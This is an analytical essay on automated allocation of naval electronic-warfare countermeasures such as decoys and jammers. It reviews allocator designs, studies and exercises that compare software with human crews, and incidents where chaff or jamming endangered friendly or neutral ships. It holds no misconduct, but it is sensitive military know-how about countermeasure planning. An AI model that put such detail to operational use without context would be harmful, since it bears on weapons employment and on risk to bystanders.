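Casterline and colleagues also built an allocator of this kind, but theirs schedules a single transceiver rather than matching decoys to missiles. The transceiver has to divide its time between listening, to learn how enemy transmitters behave, and jamming them. The software keeps a set of hypotheses about each transmitter's pattern and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. It listens more when uncertainty is high and jams the transmitters with the highest assigned value when uncertainty is low.

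The simulation had 24 frequency channels and 8 transmitters, each with a random value from 1 to 4, and ran for 1,000 trials. On average, the allocator scored better than jamming channels at random and worse than a strategy that knew every pattern perfectly. It also learned the patterns faster than software that listened at random.

Random jamming is a weak baseline, so beating it is only a first step. The study did not compare the allocator with a human operator or a sensible fixed schedule. The perfect-knowledge strategy is a useful upper limit, but no real system could follow it because it requires information about the future. The simulation also simplified the problem, since the transmitters repeated their patterns periodically and never interfered with one another, and the allocator could identify every pulse it received. Casterline and colleagues acknowledge clear gaps between this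 and an operational system, and say that at least some of the assumptions must change. They had not solved the problem of communication delays, which arises when the method is extended to several ships or aircraft. Stevens, Eddins and colleagues (2022), in *Resource Management Architecture for Electronic Warfare Networks*, a companion article from the same Johns Hopkins laboratory, found no complete solution to that networked problem in the published literature.

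The guarantee behind Bayesian reasoning holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses. If an enemy transmitter behaves in a way that none of them covers, the software can become steadily more confident in a wrong answer. Exact updating is also usually too slow, so designers approximate it, which weakens the guarantee further.

Reinforcement learning does not use explicit hypotheses. The software plays many simulated engagements and adjusts itself to increase its score. Several of the recent papers in Arslan's review use it, and Arslan's own thesis uses machine learning for one step, ranking the threats. Other researchers train software on the choices of expert players. A trained network answers quickly, but there is no guarantee of how close its plan is to the best one, and its test results apply to the simulator in which it trained. Casterline and colleagues decided against an off-the-shelf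 learner partly because building in engineers' knowledge reduces the data needed. They note that the designers' assumptions can exclude some good strategies.

A designer can forbid an action with a constraint that no plan may break, or can attach a penalty to it and rely on the software to avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a decoy towards a friendly ship carries a penalty of 5. If the launch saves 6 elsewhere, the software will launch the decoy. Before delegating, a reviewer should find out which prohibitions are constraints and which are only penalties.

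### What a reviewer should ask for

The first thing to check is the maximum running time. Laird's timings are averages over ten runs, and an average of three seconds could include an occasional run of ten. Integer programs are especially prone to this because two raids of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. The supplier should report the longest time over thousands of crowded raids, run on the ship's own computer with its other software running, and measured from the arrival of sensor data to the appearance of the recommendation. In the earlier invented case of a missile flying at 800 metres per second, the crew had 12 seconds to choose. A three-second calculation would take a quarter of that time, during which the missile would cover 2.4 kilometres.

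Anyone deciding whether to delegate also needs to know what the allocator does when it runs out of time. Benaskeur and colleagues describe anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are stopped and improve it if they get longer. A sound design starts with the plan that a fixed rule produces and spends the remaining time looking for a better one. The allocator also needs a fallback for when it detects a signal that has no row in the effectiveness table, loses contact with the helicopter that carries a jammer, or faces more missiles than it has countermeasures. The supplier should say what the software does in each case and test the fallback separately, because the crew is most likely to need it in the largest raid.

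Reproducible output means that the same inputs give the same recommendation. Without it, investigators can't reconstruct an accident, and testers can't tell whether a software update changed anything. Several common design choices undermine this. Genetic algorithms use random numbers, and a search that stops after two seconds gets further on an idle computer than on a busy one. The software also needs a rule for choosing between equally good actions, which Casterline and colleagues found to be common in their problem. They choose the action whose result varies least, whereas Chen and colleagues choose at random in their experiments. Random numbers are acceptable if the software records the seed that generated them, along with the inputs, the version of the table and where the search stopped.

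A related problem is advice that keeps changing. In the Bayesian example, one new signal reversed both assignments, and a crew that had begun to act on the old plan would have had to undo it. Laird recommends a persistence constraint, which penalises the optimiser for changing its previous recommendation so that it does so only for a substantial gain. Each recommendation then depends on the one before, so the log has to include the previous recommendation too. The size of the penalty needs testing, since too high a penalty would hold the crew to a plan after the evidence favoured a different one.

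The last request, and probably the one suppliers answer least often, is for an analysis of how sensitive the recommendations are to the table. For each recommendation in the test set, the supplier should give the break-even value of the entries that matter, as with the 0.5 for D on A, and compare it with the evidence for the entry. If the 0.8 came from eight successes in ten trials, Wilson's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94, so the trials can't quite rule out that the "optimal" plan is the worse one. Eighty successes in a hundred trials would give roughly 0.71 to 0.87 and rule that out, at least until the enemy modifies the missile.

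The size of a possible mistake matters as well as its probability. If D's true effect on A could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, choosing the optimal plan over the greedy one loses 2 at worst and gains 4 at best. Most commanders would choose the optimal plan, but one who wanted the best worst-case outcome would choose the greedy plan.

Several entries are often wrong for the same reason, so changing one at a time isn't enough. If all of D's trials took place in calm weather, every number in D's column may be too high. When the whole column shrinks in proportion, the plans break even only when D's effect on A falls to about 0.37, because the greedy plan relies on D too. In this example shared errors do less damage than a single wrong entry, but in another raid they could do more. A supplier should therefore vary single entries, whole columns and the values at risk, and report how often the recommendation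 changes and how much expected loss each change involves.

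## Comparing the algorithm with a trained crew

The argument for delegating allocation to software usually has four premises:

1. The crew has too little time to choose.
2. Threats and countermeasures combine in too many ways for people to weigh.
3. The algorithm allocates better than the crew does.
4. A wrong soft-kill choice costs little, so the software's mistakes are tolerable.

Whether mistakes do little harm depends on who else is near the ship, and should be checked separately. The other three premises are about the crew and the software, and they don't support delegation equally. If the software finds better plans than the crew and the officer has time to order them, decision support gives the ship those plans and leaves the decision with the officer. Only the shortage of time favours delegation over decision support.

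The benefit of delegation depends on how often the officer's order comes too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the crew's own plan stops a raid with probability 0.6 and the allocator's plan stops it with probability 0.8. The officer always orders the allocator's plan, but in one raid in ten the order comes too late to do any good. Decision support then stops the raid with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and delegation could add at most 0.08. If the order is late in only one raid in a hundred, delegation could add 0.008. If the officer sometimes catches a bad recommendation, either gain would be smaller and might become a loss. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the order arrives too late, and suppliers rarely provide that number.

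### How short the time is

Engineers have expected since at least the 1980s that ships would run out of time for human decisions. Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009), in *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, quote a 1988 book by D. G. Kiely, who predicted that software would assess the sensor data and launch decoys by itself because officers would no longer be able to keep up. Their project, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated missile attacks on a ship that had both soft and hard kill, with human delays of zero, four and six seconds. They concluded that the ship could tolerate a delay of only a few seconds, and that in the hardest case the system should offer the officer only a veto.

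The human delays in that model are estimates, so the simulation can show the effect of a given delay but not how long officers really take. The result also depends on what the officer has to approve. In the earlier invented raid of four fast missiles, the officer had 12 seconds. Approving four assignments at four seconds each would take 16 seconds, while approving one plan that covers all four missiles would take four. It is doubtful that anyone can judge a plan in four seconds, but the shortage of time depends partly on how the software is designed.

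The best evidence for that comes from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a US Navy research programme. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace it to two incidents: the Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The Stark's crew failed to defend their ship, but the Vincennes's crew fired on a civilian aircraft, so it would have been a mistake simply to make crews act faster.

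Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe errors that experienced officers made in demanding scenarios with the displays of the time. Officers confused track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing, and attached one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track however much new information came in. Much of the work they got wrong is record-keeping, which a computer does well and can do without choosing any weapon.

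The researchers built a prototype display to take over the bookkeeping, and deliberately left the decisions to the officers. It showed each track's history as a picture, a timeline of the planned responses with the best moment for each, and the evidence for and against the current assessment.

Eight expert teams, built around a ship's captain and tactical action officer, then tested the prototype in a simulator. Each team played four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. Measured against the judgment of five independent experts, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks with the prototype in the early and middle parts of the scenarios. The difference disappeared late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. With the prototype, teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in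 time against imminent threats, and they spent less of their time asking one another for basic data.

Morrison and colleagues tested only eight teams and couldn't separate the effects of the individual display modules. Their scenarios were crowded peacekeeping situations in which the hard part was working out which of many ambiguous tracks were hostile. A better display may help less against a raid of four obvious missiles. Even so, they found that a better display can help crews act sooner without software choosing for them. A fair trial of an allocator should therefore give the comparison crew a good display. Otherwise, the allocator will get credit for improvements the display could have produced.

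### Combinations and massed raids

The task analysis behind TADMUS found that commanders chose about 94% of their actions by recognising which planned tactic fitted the situation and the rules of engagement. For the other 6%, they worked out a strategy from past experience. The number of possible plans matters less because officers don't choose by comparing them. The risk is that an officer recognises a tactic that suits each missile alone but fails when ten arrive together.

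Canadian defence researchers Benaskeur, Irandoust and colleagues (2011) write in *Decision Support Tool for Anti-Ship Missile Defence Operations* that experienced operators respond efficiently to several threats in sequence. When threats arrive together or in quick succession, operators' decisions tend to fall short of the best beyond a certain number of targets. This finding is plausible and probably the most useful one for deciding where to use automation, because it suggests leaving small raids to the crew and helping the crew with large ones. But the claim rests on two studies from 1993 and 2005, and the 2011 paper doesn't give the number of targets at which performance drops. That number would surely depend on the ship, the displays and the training, so a navy would have to measure it with its own crews.

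The same paper describes CORALS (Combat Resource Allocation Support), a planner for Canadian frigates that is meant to help in exactly those raids. It works in steps:

- For each threat, it makes a plan as if that threat were alone, using tables of how likely each action is to succeed.
- It shifts the start time of each action so that the action takes effect when its chance of success is highest.
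- It puts all the single-threat plans together and looks for conflicts, such as two actions that need the same radar at the same moment.
- It removes the conflicts, by rescheduling actions where it can and dropping them where it can't, and keeps the best conflict-free plan it has found.

The operator chooses whether CORALS maximizes the ship's probability of survival or minimizes the total threat level expected to survive. The operator can also limit planning time, after which CORALS returns its best plan so far. CORALS accounts for timing, which Manne's formula leaves out, and for many of the interactions between actions. A main attraction of decoys is that one can affect several targets at once, but the 2011 version couldn't plan for such actions.

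The interactions matter because they defeat simple rules of thumb. Benaskeur (2009), in *Combat Resource Management (11bm) Applied Research Project (ARP)*, gives a condition for two soft-kill measures helping each other. If one succeeds alone with probability p₁ and the other with p₂, the pair is better than independent when its joint probability p₃ satisfies

1 − p₃ < (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two responses work with probabilities p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.3. If trials show 0.2 instead, the responses work better together than they would if independent, and a planner that assumes independence will undervalue the combination. Responses can also interfere with each other. A decoy cloud, for example, can shorten the range of the ship's own radar while the radar is guiding an interceptor. An officer handling one threat can remember these effects,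 but with six threats each response may interfere with several others, so software that checks every pair has an advantage.

In large raids, the software often has to accept an approximate answer too, so the number of combinations alone doesn't show that its answer is better than the officer's. That requires comparing the two, which the CORALS paper didn't do. It compared the planner's features with those of other planners and reported that the planner had proved efficient in experiments, but it gave no figure for how the planner performed compared with a crew.

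### The 2018 missile-defence study

The most detailed public comparison is in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its Lincoln Laboratory and a Boston hospital. The hospital took part because the researchers also tried the method on assigning nurses and beds.

For missile defence they used Strike Group Defender, a training game in which a player protects a ship with decoys alone. The game had five types of decoy and ten types of threat, and each decoy had a specified effectiveness against each threat. Missiles arrived over time, so a decoy that worked when the player launched it could later steer a newer missile towards the ship. The player had to choose each decoy's type, position and launch time.

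| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Missile neutralised | +10,000 |
| Each second a missile homes on a decoy | +2 |
| Missile hits the ship | −5,000 |
| Each second a missile homes on the ship | −1 |
| Each decoy launched | −25 to −1,000, by type |

The full data set has 311 games, played by 35 people across 45 threat configurations. The players were staff and contractors at a federally funded research centre. Some had professional experience or training in missile defence, and others were only "generally knowledgeable" about it. For the test, the researchers kept the 16 configurations in which at least one player had stopped every missile, which left 162 games by 27 players.

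The software learned from good games, a method Gombolay and colleagues call apprenticeship scheduling. When an expert launches one decoy, the choice doesn't show how the expert would rank all the alternatives, only that the expert preferred this launch to each of the others. The software therefore turns each decision into a set of paired comparisons.

As an invented example, suppose three launches are available. The software describes each by how many missiles it would draw off and how many it would steer into the ship: X is (2, 0), Y is (1, 0) and Z is (2, 1). The expert chooses X. The software subtracts the descriptions and records X − Y = (1, 0) and X − Z = (0, −1) as examples of a better choice, and the reversed differences, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), as examples of a worse one. It makes no example from Y and Z, because the expert's choice doesn't show which of them is better. After enough decisions,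 a classifier can learn that drawing off more missiles is good, that steering one into the ship is bad, and roughly how the expert weighs one against the other.

Call the classifier f, so that f(i, j) is its estimate that an expert would take action i rather than action j. In a new situation the software picks the action i with the largest value of

Σⱼ f(i, j),

which is the action that does best against all the others. A second classifier decides whether to take that action now or wait. Both are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Because the method looks at two actions at a time, software that has learned from games with ten missiles can play a game with twenty. It also has an odd flaw, which the authors acknowledge: nothing stops f from preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

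The researchers trained the software on successful games from 15 of the 16 configurations, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on all 16. The learned policy averaged 87,540 points with a standard deviation of 16,842. The players averaged 74,728 with a spread of 26,824. The policy scored above the players' average in 12 configurations and below it in 4.

Twelve wins out of 16 is decent evidence, but weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a significance level of p < 0.011, which corresponds to 13 or more wins. If each side were equally likely to win each configuration, the chance of 12 or more wins would be 0.038, which is still below the paper's 0.05 threshold, but not by much.

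The policy's average score was 12,812 points higher. Stopping a missile instead of being hit by it is worth 15,000 points, so the advantage was equivalent to a little less than one missile per game. Some of it may have come from using fewer or cheaper decoys rather than stopping more missiles, and the average scores don't show how much. The scoring also penalizes the fifth hit no more than the first, although a real ship may not be able to fight after one. A player who cared only about avoiding any hit could reasonably have launched more decoys and scored lower.

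More importantly, the policy beat an average, taken in each configuration over everyone who had played it, about ten games each. Under the researchers' selection rule, at least one player had stopped every missile in each of the 16 configurations, but the paper doesn't report how the policy compared with those players. The software learned from winning games and was then compared with an average that included losing ones. A trained crew might well play more like the winners. None of the players took part as a member of a ship's team, working at familiar consoles with an officer and an EW operator who had practised together.

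The result does support the claim that software can consistently reproduce good play from only 15 examples. Its scores varied less than the players', which has some value at sea because the best officer may be asleep during a missile attack.

The game also removed the main uncertainty, which is how well each decoy will work. The effectiveness table was known and fixed, so any decoy it rated well did work well. The software's inputs included indicators of whether a given decoy would distract a missile, leave it unaffected or lure it into the ship, which nobody on a real ship knows for certain. An error in the table can make the "optimal" plan the worse one, as in the earlier worked example, and a test with a perfect table can't measure how often that happens.

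The game generated threats at random, which stopped players from memorising a scenario, but no opponent studied the software's behaviour and changed the attack to exploit it.

### Speeding up the exact search

The second half of the paper uses the learned policy to help an exact solver, and the claim to do better than people is stronger there. In the combined method, COVAS, the learned policy plays through a new scenario to produce a complete plan. At each step, a quick check rejects any launch that breaks the rules of the problem, such as one that would steer a missile into the ship. If the policy's first choice fails this check, the software tries its second. A commercial solver then uses the finished plan as its starting point.

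A good starting point shortens a branch-and-bound search because the solver can discard more branches early, which saves a lot of time when there are millions of them. In the invented example with jammer J and decoy D, no plan that sends J to missile C can save more than 10. A solver that starts from the plan with both countermeasures on A, which saves 9.8, has to search that branch. A solver that starts from the greedy plan, which saves 11.4, can discard it immediately.

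On average across the 16 configurations, COVAS was 6.7 times as fast as the solver alone at reaching the proven optimum, and 3.1 times as fast at finding a plan better than a human expert's. The researchers then trained it on a scenario with 10 missiles and tested it on larger ones. The average speed-up grew with the size of the raid, from 4.6 times for 10 missiles to 7.9 times for 15 and 9.5 times for 20.

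These speed-ups are ratios, but a ship needs an answer within seconds. If the plain solver took 190 seconds on a raid (an invented figure), a 9.5-fold speed-up would cut that to 20 seconds, which is still too long if the crew has 12. Like other exact methods, COVAS can stop early and return its best plan so far, and a navy would probably have to use it that way.

A bad starting plan slows the solver but doesn't change its final answer, so if a new type of missile makes the learned policy a poor guide, the solver still finds the best plan its model allows. In separate tests on invented scheduling problems, the researchers deliberately corrupted the starting plans. The advantage over the plain solver disappeared once the starting plan's objective value (lower is better) was between 1.12 and 1.88 times that of the best plan, depending on the type of problem and mistake.

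No person can outscore a proven optimum under the rules of the game, so the algorithm's superiority follows almost automatically once everyone accepts the model. The dispute is then about whether the model is right. The solver may also have had more information than the players. Its scenarios specify which missiles come, from where and when, while a player sees them appear one by one. A crew at sea also sees them one by one, as does any allocator on board.

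### Newer tests against people

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies' software and military staff solved the same planning problems. The experiments covered battle management in general, with jammers as one resource among several, but they are the most recent direct comparisons.

In the second experiment, the software matched weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, it produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams of people did, with accuracy on par with theirs. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, and the Air Force said that a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Faster recommendations are useful to a planning staff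 even if they are no more accurate, but ten seconds is a long time for a ship under attack.

The software did much better in the third experiment, in the autumn of 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software took under a minute, and 97% of its options were viable and tactically valid.

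Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training, from rerouting aircraft to protecting a drifting Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of EW. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, and the people forgot parts of them under pressure.

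Staff at the company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that the algorithm could process them. That was legitimate, and a navy could do the same before a ship sails, but the score reflects a good deal of human work as well as the tool. It was also the best score of six tools, and Breaking Defense does not give the other five scores. Ohlund said that none of the six was ready for operational use.

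This is evidence that software beats people at absorbing unfamiliar reference data and quickly producing acceptable plans, and some of that advantage will carry over to a warship facing an unfamiliar mix of missiles. It is weaker evidence about a crew that has drilled the same responses for months. As in the 2018 game, the organisers supplied the probabilities that each weapon or jammer would work. Evaluators called a plan "valid" if they judged it workable, which doesn't show that it was the better choice.

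People and software together can also do better than the software alone. Cummings, How and colleagues had operators guide an automated planner for a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralised targets. The operators improved the system's performance by up to 50%, except on tasks that called for precise and rapid calculation. Matching ten missiles to ten decoys in a few seconds is largely calculation, so this result gives little reason to let the crew adjust assignments by hand and more reason to let them correct the planner's information about the situation.

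### What attacks and exercises show

Supporters of automation often point to ships that never used the defences they had. Andrews and colleagues cite two attacks as evidence of the missile threat. The attack on Stark in 1987 killed 37 sailors, and a Hezbollah missile killed four on the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Lebanon in 2006.

By the usual account, Stark's crew was tracking the Iraqi aircraft that fired on the ship. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and the crew launched no decoys before the first missile hit. The ship's Phalanx gun could engage missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. The Israeli navy had not expected Hezbollah to have an anti-ship missile like the one that hit Hanit, and the ship's defences were not fully active.

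Better allocation would not have helped in either case, because neither crew got as far as choosing between countermeasures. Operator-supervised soft kill might have helped. If Stark had carried a system that launched decoys whenever its receiver recognised a missile's radar, the ship could have launched them without anyone first deciding that the aircraft was hostile. But it is a large assumption that the receiver would have recognised the radar, since that depends on detection and on the threat library.

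Automatic decoy launch would also have depended on the crew leaving the system switched on. Crews that don't expect an attack have ordinary reasons to keep automatic defences off, such as friendly aircraft nearby, and the crew that left Phalanx on standby would probably have done the same with automatic decoys. So the two attacks are evidence for automatic launch only if captains are willing to use it in waters they believe are safe. Those are also the waters where a false alarm is most likely to involve a neutral ship or aircraft, as when Vincennes shot down an airliner with a missile.

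The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), whose author's company develops cognitive EW, cites two 2025 exercises as more recent evidence. According to the article, about ten drone operators at exercise Hedgehog in Estonia made two NATO battalions ineffective in half a day, and a Ukrainian-led team at Dynamic Messenger off Portugal beat NATO naval forces in all five scenarios and sank a frigate undetected. The author blames the lack of AI-enabled EW that could have found and disrupted the drones.

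The Hedgehog claim comes with no description of the rules, the scoring or the battalions' jammers, so a reviewer can learn little from it. More is known about Dynamic Messenger. Several outlets repeat the five-out-of-five result, but all from one report in the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. UNN's *Ukraine sank at least one NATO frigate in exercises* attributes the result to a Ukrainian who took part, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian-led team simulates sea drone strike on NATO frigate in Portugal exercises* adds that the winning side included American, British and Spanish units. The result therefore rests on one participant with an interest in it, who is not necessarily wrong.

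The rules explain much of the score. The Public's *Ukrainian maritime drones highlighted the vulnerability of NATO forces during exercises* reports that nobody hit a real target. The side that locked on first won, with video as proof, and a drone counted as intercepted if the ship's crew spotted it first. Under those rules, a frigate that sees the drone late loses, whatever its jammers and decoys could have done. This is consistent with Odessa Journal's *Ukraine wins all 5 scenarios at NATO REPMUS 2025 Naval exercises*, which attributes the frigate's loss to detection systems that failed to notice fast unmanned boats approaching.

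NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Allies Advance Maritime Innovation through Dynamic Messenger 2025* (2025) describes the exercise's purpose as exploring how new technology could fit into NATO operations. The organisers weren't running a contest between human and automated defence. In Defense News' *Ukraine navy, a battle-tested force, plays enemy in NATO drone drill* (2025), Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida of the Portuguese Navy says of REPMUS, the linked exercise that Portugal led: "The question is not who is winning". He was more interested in developing tactics.

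The exercises are reasonable evidence that cheap drones with experienced operators can surprise NATO forces, so a navy should probably buy better sensors and jammers. But they do little to support delegating allocation, because an allocator can only assign equipment that a ship has, and even in the company author's account, the EW equipment that could have stopped the drones was missing or inadequate.

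## Checking for harm to friendly forces and bystanders

The premise that a wrong soft-kill choice does little harm rests on the observations that a jammed radio link works again when the jamming stops and that nobody has selected a person as a target. The Strategist's article on Australian policy calls jamming a drone's control link "reversible" and argues that it should therefore have lighter rules than weapons.

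Jamming an aircraft by mistake is usually less harmful than firing a missile at it. If USS Vincennes had wrongly jammed the Iranian airliner in 1988 instead of shooting at it, the people on board would very probably have lived. But the effects of electronic countermeasures are not always reversible. A crew can switch off a jammer but can't recall a decoy. Even if a jammed link recovers, an aircraft may have crashed while the link was down. A missile diverted from the ship also keeps flying and may hit something else.

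A designer can account for other people by adding a second sum to the objective function, so that the allocator minimises

Σⱼ vⱼ Lⱼ(S) + Σₖ wₖ Hₖ(S).

The first sum is the defended ship's expected loss for a set of launches S, as before. In the second, k indexes the other parties the countermeasures could affect, Hₖ(S) is the probability that S harms party k, and wₖ is the loss if it does. Without the second sum, the total would leave out harm to other parties, such as a merchant ship a mile away.

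### Where a diverted missile goes

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included two aircraft carriers. The warships responded with chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar. In a written answer in Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, defence minister Peter Blaker said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship at the edge of their search area. The official despatch in The London Gazette (1982) records 12 deaths, including that of the ship's master. Blaker's earlier list of the lost cargo, in Hansard (1982), includes three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters.

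In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), a former officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack on Atlantic Conveyor from the inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses' letters. By his account, the frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff, and the missiles passed through it and searched for a new target. Ahead of them were the carrier HMS Hermes, which was firing its own chaff, and Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit them. Chaff was probably not the only cause. Hermes had ordered the merchant ship to make a turn that exposed its side to the missiles, and Brooks suspects that someone garbled the order.

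*Exocet AM.39 / MM.40*, a history of the missile in combat, classes the attack as "successfully defended" because the missiles missed Ambuscade, although they went on to hit Atlantic Conveyor. No software allocated countermeasures that day, but an allocator designed to protect only Ambuscade would have scored the result the same way. Its objective would also need to include the expected loss of Atlantic Conveyor, which is her value multiplied by the chance that a diverted missile would hit her.

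Counting harm to bystanders can change the best plan, as this invented example shows. A missile will certainly hit a warship worth 10 unless the crew launches a decoy, which can go in position 1 or position 2. A merchant ship worth 6 is nearby. From position 1, the decoy diverts the missile with probability 0.9, but 40% of diverted missiles then hit the merchant ship. From position 2, it diverts the missile with probability 0.8, and only 5% of diverted missiles then hit the merchant ship.

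| Plan | Chance of hitting warship | Chance of hitting merchant ship | Expected loss, warship only | Expected loss, both ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Position 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| Position 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.24 |

An allocator that considers only the warship chooses position 1, but one that also considers the merchant ship chooses position 2, as it would for any merchant ship valued above about 3.1.

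Part of this term would have been practical even in 1982, since Ambuscade's warfare officer had noted that Atlantic Conveyor was two to three miles away. The probabilities are much harder to get because they depend on what the missile does after it leaves a decoy, which the enemy doesn't publish and may change. A reviewer should expect a supplier to have rough estimates, or a simpler rule against launches that would probably send the missile towards a known ship.

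The term might not have changed the decision. Brooks reports that Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, had agreed with his superiors that major damage to either carrier would almost certainly end the campaign. If the carriers are valued that highly, it is better to send the missiles almost anywhere else. But having to assign a value to the merchant ship might have led someone to ask beforehand why she was there without chaff. After the attack, Woodward wrote in his diary that using merchant ships "as spare targets" was probably a bad idea unless they had chaff too. He later told Brooks that he would not have authorised turning the ship into danger.

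*Soviet Military Science and Falklands Conflict* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1986) reports that Soviet analysts reached a similar conclusion. They held that chaff had saved Hermes and led to the loss of Atlantic Conveyor, and that every ship therefore needs to be able to defend itself. This is good advice for ships sailing with a navy, but it does not protect neutral ships passing nearby, such as tankers.

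### Automatic defences that react to each other

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was off Kuwait shelling Iraqi-held territory when Iraq fired an anti-ship missile at the coalition force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* says that a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot the missile down and that Missouri fired chaff during the engagement. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away, and its Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

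The department says the gun malfunctioned, "for some reason". TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports instead that the chaff fell between the two ships and the gun locked on to it. If so, the gun may have done what its settings allowed. The two accounts also conflict on timing. TWZ places the burst during a second alarm that afternoon, after another British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile. If TWZ is right, there was no missile for the chaff to divert, and a reviewer should count the damage as harm from a false alarm.

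Each ship's decision left out a different factor. Jarrett's gun did not account for the risk of hitting whatever lay behind its target. Adding that check would have been practical, because it takes only the friendly ship's bearing and distance and a rule against firing in that direction. But under that rule, the gun can't stop a missile that approaches from the same direction.

Missouri's choice did not account for the risk of setting off a neighbour's gun, which is harder to estimate. The allocator would need to know which nearby ships had automatic defences switched on and how those defences respond to each kind of decoy. Ships can share their positions and settings over a data link, but testers have to establish the responses. With five ships that have automatic defences, one ship's launch could set off another's gun in 20 ways, and more if different decoys are counted separately.

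Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, lists the integration of hard and soft kill among future engineering challenges for US destroyers and carriers. That problem arises even within a single ship, which suggests that a complete solution was still far off six years ago. He also says that data from other units arrive with varying delays, errors and gaps. During a ten-second delay, a ship moving at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres, which hardly matters, but a helicopter at 70 metres per second covers 700.

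People make these mistakes too. In the 1982 attack, six missiles from the carrier HMS Invincible exploded near Hermes, and Brooks thinks Invincible had probably fired them at Hermes's chaff. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets within about a minute and hit one of them, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The call "Stop shooting at us" went out on a voice circuit only after someone outside the cruiser had noticed the friendly tracks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets had appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have identified them. So the allocator's rate of such errors should be compared with the crew's.

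Newer decoys will probably make this harder. TWZ's *Nulka Combat Use Shows Warships Need Longer-Lasting Electronic Warfare-Enabled Decoys* quotes a US admiral who wants offboard systems that last longer than Nulka, for "tens of minutes or longer". TWZ suggests groups of such decoys could imitate whole fleets. Longer-lasting decoys would give friendly crews and automatic defences more time to mistake them for something real. An allocator that launches one should therefore at least report it to every ship in company.

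### Interference with radios, radars and satellite navigation

A jammer can disrupt receivers it was not aimed at if they are listening on the same frequencies and the jamming is strong enough relative to their intended signal. Jamming power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer that just overwhelms one receiver at 5 kilometres can overwhelm a similar one at 50 kilometres if the intended signal there is 100 times weaker. Satellite-navigation receivers are vulnerable because the signals they use are very weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres. Aircraft are especially exposed because at altitude they have a clear line to distant transmitters.

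Which friendly forces and bystanders a jammer affects depends on what it is meant to jam. Jamming a missile's radar can disturb other radars on nearby frequencies, including friendly ones, but should not affect satellite navigation. Jamming drones is more likely to affect radios and satellite navigation, because drones depend on both. Friendly drones, airliners and fishing boats depend on them too.

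The Strategist's article concedes that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications, but gives no example or estimate of the harm. In one case from civil aviation, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in spring 2024 after satellite-navigation interference, which Estonia blamed on Russia, forced two of its aircraft to turn back. This shows what interference can do to airliners, but it is little evidence of how often a ship's defences would do the same, because the interference did not come from a warship defending itself for a minute or two.

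Most interruptions end without damage, so the premise that jamming is reversible is strongest here. But harm doesn't grow steadily with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly drone can safely lose its control link for up to 10 seconds but crashes after that, and that the crash counts as a harm of 3. If the designer sets a penalty of 0.02 per second of jamming, 20 seconds counts as a harm of only 0.4, and the allocator would jam for that long whenever the benefit exceeded 0.4, even though the drone would crash. A 10-second limit on continuous jamming avoids this and is easier to test.

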